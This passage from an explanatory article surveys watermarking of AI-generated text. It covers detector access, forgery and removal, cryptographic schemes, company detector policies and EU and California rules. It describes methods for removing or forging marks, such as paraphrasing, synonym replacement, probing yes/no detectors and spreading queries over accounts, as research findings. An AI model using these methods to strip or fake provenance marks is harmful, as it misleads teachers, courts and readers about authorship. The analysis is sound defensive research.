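| Forgery by changing 10% of words, Aaronson's rule | 0.2% | 0.3% | 56% |
| Forgery by paraphrasing, green lists | 0.4% | 1.1% | 79% |

Publishing the key lets anyone compute the token scores, which makes forgery practical, as the last column shows. Yes/no answers barely help a forger, and they help with removal mainly because the attacker learns when to stop. Paraphrasing without a detector already removed most marks, so keeping the detector private mostly protects against people who want to change only a few words.

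### Answering queries while keeping the key

Detector access lets outsiders submit texts and see the detector's answers without holding the key. More detailed answers give an attacker more information. If the detector returns a p-value, an attacker can submit a text with and without a certain word and work out how much that word contributed. Milis and colleagues found that p-values are about as useful to an attacker as token scores.

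Even yes/no answers can reveal information about the secret key. Suppose an attacker damages a codeword until the parity-check detector only just accepts it. If flipping one more bit changes the answer to "no", the flip probably breaks more secret checks than it repairs. An attacker who tests many bits this way can gradually learn about the checks.

Christ and Gunn's original proof of robustness doesn't cover this attacker, because it assumes that the editor chooses the errors without seeing any codewords. A code with *adaptive* robustness withstands an editor who collects codewords first. Alrabiah and colleagues proved that a slightly modified parity-check code has this property at any error rate below one half. Far more checks fit the public matrix than the operator uses, and an editor who can't tell which ones the operator picked can't aim errors at them.

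If the code also has to carry a message, the limit falls to one quarter. A codeword for 0 and a codeword for 1 agree in about half their positions, so an attacker can build a string that differs from each in only a quarter of all positions, and no decoder can decode that string as both 0 and 1.

Alrabiah and colleagues then let the attacker query the detector. Their definition compares the real code with an imaginary service that has no key. When a user requests a codeword, the service returns fresh random bits and keeps a copy. When a user submits a string, the service accepts it only if it differs from a stored copy in at most a fraction δ of positions. A code is *ideal* if no efficient attacker can tell the real encoder and decoder from this service. The decoder's answers then can't help an attacker find the key, because a service with no key could have given the same answers.

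The ordinary parity-check detector doesn't meet this definition, since it has no sharp cutoff at δ. Alrabiah and colleagues fix this by making each codeword carry a random string, the message and an authentication tag. A PRF takes the random string and the message and produces the tag and all the randomness used in encoding. The decoder can therefore check the tag, rebuild the original codeword exactly and count how many bits have changed. Its answer depends only on that count, which the attacker already knows.

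The construction works for any δ below one quarter if LPN is subexponentially hard, but it handles only substitutions. A version for codes with a public embedding key tolerates a smaller share of errors, and its proof treats a hash function as truly random.

These guarantees apply to codewords, and a marked text is only a noisy copy of one. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* points out that a text very close to a genuine response may be far from that response's codeword, while a text unlike any response may be close to a codeword. An error limit of one quarter is also tight for language models, since the error rate in Wang and colleagues' experiment was close to that limit before any editing, even at the most favourable temperature.

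For images, *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* defines security against an attacker who submits a batch of queries to the detector, sees all the answers and only then receives the image whose watermark they must remove. The paper compares adding these queries to moving from IND-CPA to a stronger encryption standard, IND-CCA1, in which the attacker can also request decryptions before seeing the target. An attacker can get around a per-account query limit by spreading a batch over many accounts.

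The scheme uses a new transformation for each image, based on a random number that is hidden in the image and protected by a long-term secret, so answers about old images don't help with a new one. No efficient attacker can do noticeably better than someone who adds random noise about 1.41 times as strong. The method relies on the fixed-length list of numbers that an image model starts from, so it doesn't carry over directly to text.

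Query services still leave the operator in charge of the test. *DHMark* (2026) describes a partial remedy called PVMark, in which the operator attaches a zero-knowledge proof to each result, showing that it ran the detector correctly without revealing the key. This would help the court, but the patient would still have to hand over the medical record to the operator. *DHMark* sets a stronger goal, public verifiability, which means that anyone can check for a mark but only authorised parties can create one.

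### Putting a signature in the text

Fairoze and colleagues pursue this goal with digital signatures. In a signature scheme, a signing key turns a message into a string of bits, and a public key lets anyone check that string against the message. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly sign a new message.

Their software hides a signature in the response as follows:

1. It samples a short passage from the model in the ordinary way.
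2. It computes a hash of the passage, which is a short digest, and signs the hash. It then adds error correction and masks the result so that it looks random.
3. It writes the rest of the text in short blocks. For each block, it draws candidates from the model until one has a hash equal to the next bit of the masked signature.

The detector hashes the blocks to recover the bits, removes the mask and checks the signature with the public key. It needs neither the model nor any secret. About half the candidate blocks have the right hash, so embedding each bit takes two attempts on average.

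This fails where the next words are almost certain, because drawing again usually produces the same words and therefore the same hash. Error correction lets the software fail on a few such blocks. For every other block, the proof assumes at least α bits of min-entropy, meaning that no possible text for the block has a probability above 2^−α. Bai (2025) objects in *Let Watermarks Speak* that current language models don't meet this condition.

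The signature was 328 bits long, or 360 with error correction. With blocks of 16 or 32 characters, embedding it took about 1,000 to 2,000 tokens of text, which is longer than many chatbot answers.

Fairoze and colleagues call their scheme "distortion-free", by which they mean what Christ and colleagues call undetectability. They chose a different word to avoid confusion with public detectability. The property holds only against observers without the public key, because anyone who looks up the key can detect the mark.

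At practical block sizes, the proof guarantees little secrecy even against people without the public key. A 16-character block is about three words long and carries about three bits of entropy. By our calculation from the proof, one hash value could then have an 81% chance of occurring and the other 19%. The software must produce each value about half the time, so it would write blocks with the rarer value far too often. With 128 bits of entropy per block, the imbalance would be negligible, but the signature would fill about 42,000 words.

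GPT-4 Turbo rated 250 completions for each setting and found no clear difference in quality from unmarked text, though its ratings varied widely.

Changing one word of the signed passage also invalidates the signature. A change in a later block scrambles the bits that follow, because each block's hash covers all the blocks before it. The proof guarantees detection only if an unbroken stretch of roughly 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, twice the length of the mark, survives.

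The protection against forgery is narrow because the signature covers only the opening passage. The theorem rules out only forgeries that copy no run of text as long as that passage, which may be just 16 characters. A forger could keep the passage, read the signature bits from the genuine response and search for new blocks with matching hashes. Fairoze and colleagues made each hash depend on the earlier blocks to hinder this, but a forger could still write the new blocks in order, as the original software does.

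### When an edit changes the meaning

Signing the whole response with an ordinary signature would prevent such forgeries, but correcting one typo would then invalidate the signature. A robust watermark is meant to survive small edits, so it can also survive one that reverses the meaning. If a model writes "this drug is safe for children" and someone changes "safe" to "unsafe", a robust detector should still flag the text, making it look as if the model wrote the altered sentence.

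Bai describes this attack and another that needs no editing, in which the attacker presents genuine watermarked text as the response to a false prompt. For example, someone could ask a chatbot how to cook a steak and what to do when a pet dies, then publish the advice to sear it in a hot pan as the answer to the question about the pet.

Bai's solution is to hide hashes in the response rather than just a yes/no mark. The software embeds a hash of the prompt, then keeps embedding hashes of the text it has just written. After a small edit, the detector can still read the hashes, but they no longer match the text, so it can report that the text is marked and that someone has altered it. To expose a false prompt, the checker hashes the alleged prompt and compares the result with the embedded hash.

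Song and Shahabi (2025), in *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, consider ordinary soundness too narrow because it protects only text written independently of the key, and most people will soon have read some watermarked text. They instead define the detector's correct answers using an imagined ledger that records every prompt and response, and an explicit rule for which texts count as derived from a response. A watermark is *faithful* if no efficient attacker, even with detector access, can find a text on which the detector's answer differs from the ledger's.

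This defines both kinds of failure precisely. If the detector rejects an edited text that the ledger attributes to the model, the watermark isn't robust enough. If it accepts a text that the ledger doesn't attribute to the model, the text is a false positive, and possibly a forgery.

### Signatures that tolerate small changes

Song and Shahabi conjectured that robustness and unforgeability could coexist even when the attacker can see inside the detector. Two months later, they and Huijia Lin presented a scheme with both properties in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*. In their definition, the detector must accept a text if and only if it is close to a response that the attacker received from the model. "Close" must be defined exactly, for example as differing in at most 5% of the bits.

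With that setting, the detector would accept a text with 2% of its bits changed and reject one with 30% changed. The definition avoids the conflict by not counting small edits as forgeries, so the change from "safe" to "unsafe" would still pass. To deal with such edits, the researchers add *recoverability*, where the detector also returns the original passage so that a reader can see the model wrote "safe".

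The scheme uses a *property-preserving hash*, a digest that lets a program test whether another text is close to the original. The software signs this digest instead of the text. To check a text, the detector verifies the signature, then uses the digest to test whether the text is close enough to the original. If only a limited number of bits differ, the detector can also use the digest to find which bits changed and restore the original.

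The software writes the response in blocks and hides each block's signature in the next block. A passage passes the check if every block except the last matches the signature that follows it. These blocks must also come from one response and be in their original order, so a forger can't combine blocks from different responses. The last block has no signature after it, so the guarantee against forgery doesn't cover it.

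This guarantee is much stronger than what signing only a short opening passage provides. It also holds when the model has little choice of words. The software may then fail to embed a readable signature, but that doesn't make forgery easier.

The work is theoretical, and its measure of closeness suits text poorly because it counts changed bits at fixed positions and doesn't allow for added or deleted words. The researchers expect that a version allowing for such edits is within reach. The version with a secret detection key can tolerate a constant share of changed bits. The public version hides its signatures with the method of Fairoze and colleagues, so the share it tolerates shrinks as the text gets longer.

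### Giving out part of the detector

An operator can also share only part of its ability to detect the watermark. Milis and colleagues propose marking each token with one of two keys, chosen at random, and publishing one of the keys. An attacker who uses the public key to remove or forge the mark changes the public score much more than the private one. The operator can compute both scores and test for this imbalance.

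The test catches many attackers, but fewer of those who know about it and hold back. When such attackers forged the mark by changing up to 20% of the words, 99.9% of their texts passed the public detector and up to 45% also passed the operator's private tests. Milis and colleagues call the risk "real but bounded", but a 45% success rate is high if the mark might serve as evidence against the operator. These attackers could see the public score of every token, so a detector that gave only yes/no answers would be safer.

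*Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (Huang, Raffel and colleagues, 2026) divides detection by topic. In its main example, a conference lets each area chair check papers in one subject. An ordinary secret key would let every chair check every paper, and a public detector would let authors edit a paper until it passed.

The software first generates an unmarked response, and a classifier assigns it a topic. A *constrained* PRF turns the topic into a key for a pseudorandom code, and the software generates the response again with a codeword from that code. The master key works for every topic, while a delegated key works only for the topics its policy allows. On all other topics, the mark remains undetectable to the delegated key's holder. The operator doesn't have to store a separate key for every combination of topics, which would mean 2^50 keys for 50 yes/no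 attributes.

According to the proofs, a chair with a key for medicine can't forge marks on software papers, or remove existing marks from them through small edits. This protection doesn't extend to medical papers, where the chair's key produces the same code key that the software uses for writing, so the chair can embed the mark as well as detect it.

In a test with a small Llama model and five topics, each key detected 86–98% of texts on its own topic but also flagged 14–33% of texts on other topics. Huang, Raffel and colleagues attribute the off-topic detections to the code's high false-positive rate, so they don't necessarily mean that the keys work outside their topics. But a chair couldn't fairly accuse an author based on a detector with so many false positives.

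### Who can embed, detect and forge

In this table, forging means getting the detector to accept text that differs substantially from anything the operator's model wrote. If the detector tolerates edits, anyone can still make small changes to marked text without removing the mark.

| Arrangement | Who can embed | Who can detect | Who can forge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret key, private detector | Operator | Operator | Operator; for some schemes, outsiders who learn the pattern from many responses |
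| Published secret key | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone |
| Secret key, public yes/no service | Operator | Anyone who submits a text | Operator; outsiders rarely succeeded in tests |
| Two keys, one published | Operator; outsiders can imitate the public half | Anyone, with the public half; operator, with both | Outsiders can usually fool the public detector and sometimes the operator |
| Public-key pseudorandom code | Anyone | Holder of the secret key | Anyone |
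| Signature on a short passage | Holder of the signing key | Anyone | Holder of the signing key; outsiders who reuse a signed passage and its signature |
| Robust signatures, public version | Holder of the signing key | Anyone | Holder of the signing key; the guarantee excludes the last block |
| Keys limited by topic | Operator; others within their topics | Operator; others within their topics | Operator; others within their topics |

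## Should only the owner be able to run the detector?

As of December 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all watermark text, but none offers the general public a way to check for the mark. Aaronson told EUobserver that he was "gratified" to see the EU pass a law on marking but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle*). OpenAI has chosen to keep its text detector off the public web for now.

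### Why OpenAI held back

OpenAI had working prototypes of a text watermark for about two years before it explained why it hadn't released one. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Willison (2024), reported that people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one in a survey OpenAI commissioned in April 2023. But Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans* reported that almost 30% of users said they would use ChatGPT less if OpenAI watermarked its text. The Decoder reported that OpenAI staff discussed giving the detector to teachers, or to companies that help schools identify AI-written work.

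OpenAI gave its own reasons in an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It was putting images and audio first because it considered them riskier. It also said people could easily remove the text watermark by translating the text, rewording it with another model, or having the model insert a special character between words and then deleting that character.

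Replacing words with synonyms can make a watermark harder to detect, which is a reason to doubt its value whoever runs the detector. OpenAI's current watermark, textGrain, still has this problem. In tests on 400-token passages, the detector caught 92% before editing, 66% after synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and 17% after they replaced 25%, according to the China Science Daily article *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026).

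OpenAI also worried that a watermark could stigmatise people who use AI as a writing aid, such as non-native English speakers. This concern is about correct detections, since soundness limits false positives for all human writing. Someone who writes an essay in Portuguese and asks a model to translate it will get watermarked text, even though the ideas and arguments are their own.

OpenAI's remaining objection was that even a low false-positive rate produces many false positives across a large volume of text. At a rate of 1%, a detector would wrongly flag about 10,000 of a million human-written texts. OpenAI preferred signed metadata, which it said has no false positives. A stricter threshold would also reduce false positives, but would make the detector miss more short or edited passages.

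### What OpenAI does now

OpenAI has since decided to watermark text by default in the EU and as an option for API customers worldwide, but it has not opened the detector to the public. It still describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

Researchers and expert organisations can apply to use the detector, and OpenAI decides case by case. The tool reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark, and doesn't reveal the user, the prompt or the conversation. Rijo reported that OpenAI keeps it off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". OpenAI also plans to release the technology as open source, but outsiders would still need OpenAI's key to check ChatGPT's text.

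The concern about errors is reasonable. Suppose a school checks 10,000 essays of 400 tokens each, and ChatGPT wrote 1,000 of them with the watermark on. With a detection rate of 92% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector would flag 920 of the ChatGPT essays and 90 of the others, so about 9% of the flags would be wrong. If the students who used ChatGPT had replaced a quarter of their words with synonyms, the detector would flag only 170 of their essays and the same 90 others, so about 35% of the flags would be wrong.

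Restricting access to the detector reduces the number of people who can make this mistake, but an approved organisation would get the same false flags as anyone else. How people treat a positive result matters more. Xiang Li, the first author of the textGrain paper, told 樊 that a watermark can be a clue to where a text came from but can't show how much of it a person wrote and how much AI wrote.

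### Does a private detector stop removal and forgery?

Keeping the detector private prevents people from repeatedly editing a text and checking it until the watermark disappears. But in experiments by Milis and colleagues, yes/no answers helped attackers much less than detailed scores did. So there is a strong case against publishing the key or detailed scores, but a weaker one against offering a yes/no service. Those experiments used one small model, though, and a better attacker might learn more from yes/no answers.

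A forger can change the meaning of a genuine response with an edit too small to remove the watermark. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, raises this risk. Keeping the detector private doesn't prevent such edits, but it does make it harder for the forger to show the public a positive result. A journalist with access to the detector who checks the text will still get a positive result.

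A private detector also makes it harder for outsiders to find weaknesses before attackers do. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, published a commentary on a person who had shown how to defeat a watermark. The commentator thought Anthropic could suspend such a person's account or sue for breach of contract, but doubted it would sue.

### Who could use a detector to watch other people?

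With a public detector, an employer could check every report an employee writes, and a stranger could check years of someone's blog posts. Anthropic and OpenAI say their watermarks don't identify users, but that offers little protection when the author's name is already on the text. *Techdirt* makes a similar point in the title of its 2026 article *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*.

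People who used AI only to help with their own writing have the most to lose from this kind of checking. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) describes a communications team that asks Claude to clean up, translate or format a press release, which marks the release as AI text. *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) points out that Claude's watermark can flag text that the model only proofread, even though the Act exempts such text.

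The more Claude changes when proofreading a text, the more the writer is exposed to detection. Anthropic explains that the watermark applies only to words Claude chooses, so a few grammar corrections may leave too little signal to detect. In a translation, Claude chooses every word. Detecting the watermark doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it.

Restricting access to the detector may stop curious strangers from testing a person's writing, but it still gives the detector to some of the institutions with the most power to punish people. According to Anthropic, the organisations eligible for Claude's detector include law enforcement and educational organisations, but individual students and employees are not on the list. A university could therefore check a student's essay, and the student could not repeat the test.

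A public detector would let the student see the result too. But a student who had used Claude could also check an essay before submitting it and edit it until the watermark was gone. The university could reduce this risk by sharing the result only after making an accusation.

Users have to send the text to the company whether the service is open to everyone or only to approved organisations, so neither approach keeps the text private.

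### Would an open detector protect people from false accusations?

Like Aaronson, Ball (2026) objects to closed detectors. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* uses the phrase "Machine-Only Transparency" for marks that a detector can read but the person looking at the content cannot. Ball objects that a company can comply fully with the marking rule while a person who receives AI content learns nothing from the mark. According to Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints*, the practical needs of watermarking include trusted and accessible detection services, though watermarks are likely to be of limited use where the stakes are high.

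Access to the detector wouldn't be enough to clear someone it had wrongly flagged, because running it again on the same essay would normally give the same answer. To challenge the result, the accused person would need to know how often the detector flags human-written text and how far the essay scored above the threshold. Measuring the error rate means testing thousands of human-written texts, which a service that limits queries wouldn't allow.

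Independent researchers could measure how often the detector flags human writing and publish the results, so the risk of false accusations is a better argument for outside testing than for letting everyone run the detector. The error rate also has to be low enough for the way people use the detector. If a student submits 20 essays in a year and each has an independent 1% chance of being falsely flagged, the student has an 18% chance of at least one false flag.

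A company could also refuse to check a text, or report the result dishonestly. Refusal is already common, since most people can't get text from Gemini, Claude or ChatGPT checked. Dishonesty is harder to prove, because an outsider without the key can't easily contradict the company's result.

A public detection service would make some kinds of dishonesty easier to catch. Anyone could generate text with the company's model, submit it, and notice if the detector often failed to detect the watermark. But the company could still lie about one particular text while answering correctly about all the others. The zero-knowledge proofs described earlier could prevent this without revealing the key.

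### Sharing the job with someone else

A public body could run a single checking service for many companies. Puccetti proposes a "Centralized Verifier" that a trusted authority would set up and companies could join voluntarily. Users would submit text through a public interface. The verifier would first look for authentic metadata and, if it found none, send the text to each company's detector.

This would spare users from approaching every company separately. Anthropic's key, for instance, can't show whether OpenAI's model wrote a text, so a teacher with a negative result from Anthropic might still have to ask OpenAI and Google. Puccetti also describes a decentralised version, in which several trusted third parties would offer the service and companies would have to standardise less.

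The central service would give people access to detection, but they would still have to trust each company's result, because each company would run its own test. The service would also send a private document to every participating company. The authority could avoid both problems by holding the keys and running the detectors itself, but a single leak could then expose the watermarks of several companies.

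### Google's SynthID Detector

Google's SynthID Detector, which checks images, video and audio, is one example of a compromise. Google offered it to journalists and other selected testers in 2025, then opened it to everyone in October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, gives the date as 6 October, while Kitson (2026), in *Google's AI content detector now available to the public*, reported the opening on 7 October.

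A user uploads a file, and the service checks it for a SynthID watermark. Google DeepMind says the service recognises watermarks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, and will soon recognise Apple's. For an image, the service reports only whether it found a watermark. For video and audio, it also shows which segments contain one.

A negative result doesn't prove that a person made the file. The file may have come from a company that doesn't use SynthID, or editing may have damaged the mark. Google also warns that, very rarely, the detector can find a watermark in content that never had one.

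The service doesn't check text. Google's current description covers only images, video and audio, although Google included text when it announced the version for testers, according to ITdaily's *Google launches SynthID detector for recognizing AI-generated content*. Google's earlier forum reply that it had no public tool for checking text from its hosted Gemini models therefore still seems to apply.

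Google doesn't say in its description of SynthID who holds the keys for its partners' watermarks. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that the check in Gemini finds only Google's marks and OpenAI's website finds only OpenAI's, but the shared service finds both. Google must either be able to detect its partners' marks itself or send the files to a system that can. Either way, users upload their files to Google and rely on it to report the result.

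The service is now open to everyone, but users have to sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account, and Google told Simons that there was no alternative. Rijo reported that the service has daily limits and that its terms ban bulk checking by software. Google deletes each upload after returning the result but keeps a digital signature of the file for 24 hours.

These limits make it harder for an attacker to test many edited versions of a file, although the attacker could still spread the queries over several accounts. They also make it harder for independent researchers to measure error rates. Giving approved researchers higher limits would address this while keeping the restrictions for everyone else.

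Google could offer a similar service for text, but the results would probably be less reliable. Rijo cites a Google DeepMind test in which one version of the image watermark survived the most damaging changes tested 99.72% of the time, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. TextGrain's detector misses about a fifth of unedited 200-token passages, even at a false-positive rate of 1%. The companies ran these tests themselves and under different conditions, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, they help explain why OpenAI has opened its image and audio checks to the public but not its text detector.

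On this evidence, unreliable results are a better reason for caution about public detectors than the risk that yes/no answers will help attackers. A public text detector could refuse passages too short to check, use a strict threshold, and show the error rate with each result. It would miss many watermarked texts, but its positive results would be more useful than those of a detector that wrongly flags one text in a hundred.

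### What the EU requires

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated. The rule covers text as well as images, video and audio. It applies to companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output there, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act*. The marks must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, as far as this is technically feasible.

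The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Ball, an amending regulation gave companies until 2 December to bring systems already on the EU market into compliance, and that deadline has now passed. The Act makes an exception for AI that only assists with standard editing, but Puccetti notes that it doesn't define an assistive purpose.

Text can be marked as AI-generated without readers being told. A separate part of Article 50 requires a visible label on some AI-generated text about matters of public interest, but not if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. As Stan points out, a newspaper can therefore publish an article written entirely by AI without a label.

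Article 50(2) doesn't expressly require a free public detector. The voluntary code of practice that the Commission published on 10 June 2026 contains more detailed commitments (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Verfassungsblog (2026) explained in July that, if the Commission approved the code, a company that followed it would be presumed to comply with Article 50(2). Other companies could choose their own way to comply.

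Anthropic says that about 190 organisations have signed the code. Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text* lists OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft among them. Signatories don't have to watermark free-form text shorter than 200 tokens, according to Search Engine Journal.

Signatories to the code must offer a way to detect their marks. The law firm Freshfields says this must in principle be free, except for companies that have fewer than a million monthly users and face substantial operating costs. The code is also meant to let people verify content without trying each company's detector in turn. But according to another law firm, PLMJ, the code treats access to "less reliable mechanisms" separately, and these include watermark detection in free-form text.

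This distinction appears to allow a company to restrict access to its text detector. Anthropic describes its list of eligible organisations as consistent with its commitments under the code, even though the list excludes individual members of the public. The general promise of free detection therefore doesn't necessarily give teachers, students or readers access to a text detector.

### What California requires

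California's AI Transparency Act, as passed in 2024, requires AI providers to offer a free public detection tool for images, video and audio, but not for text. It applies to providers whose systems are publicly accessible in California and have more than a million monthly users or visitors. A later amendment moved its starting date to 2 August 2026.

Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* tested 13 companies' detectors after the law took effect and concluded that the tools needed work. It left out Anthropic, whose models don't generate photorealistic images or videos.

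| | EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | EU code of practice | California's AI Transparency Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law | Voluntary commitments | Law |
| Date | In force 2 August 2026; existing systems had until 2 December | Published 10 June 2026 | In force 2 August 2026 |
| Does it cover text? | Yes | Yes, with no watermark required for free-form text under 200 tokens | No |
| Does it require a free detector? | Not expressly | Usually, but companies can apparently restrict access to text detection | Yes, for images, video and audio |

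These rules therefore give a person in Paris or Los Angeles no clear right to use the company's detector to check a suspicious essay. Access may still widen, since Anthropic plans to open its detector to more users over time and OpenAI describes its current arrangement as a first phase.
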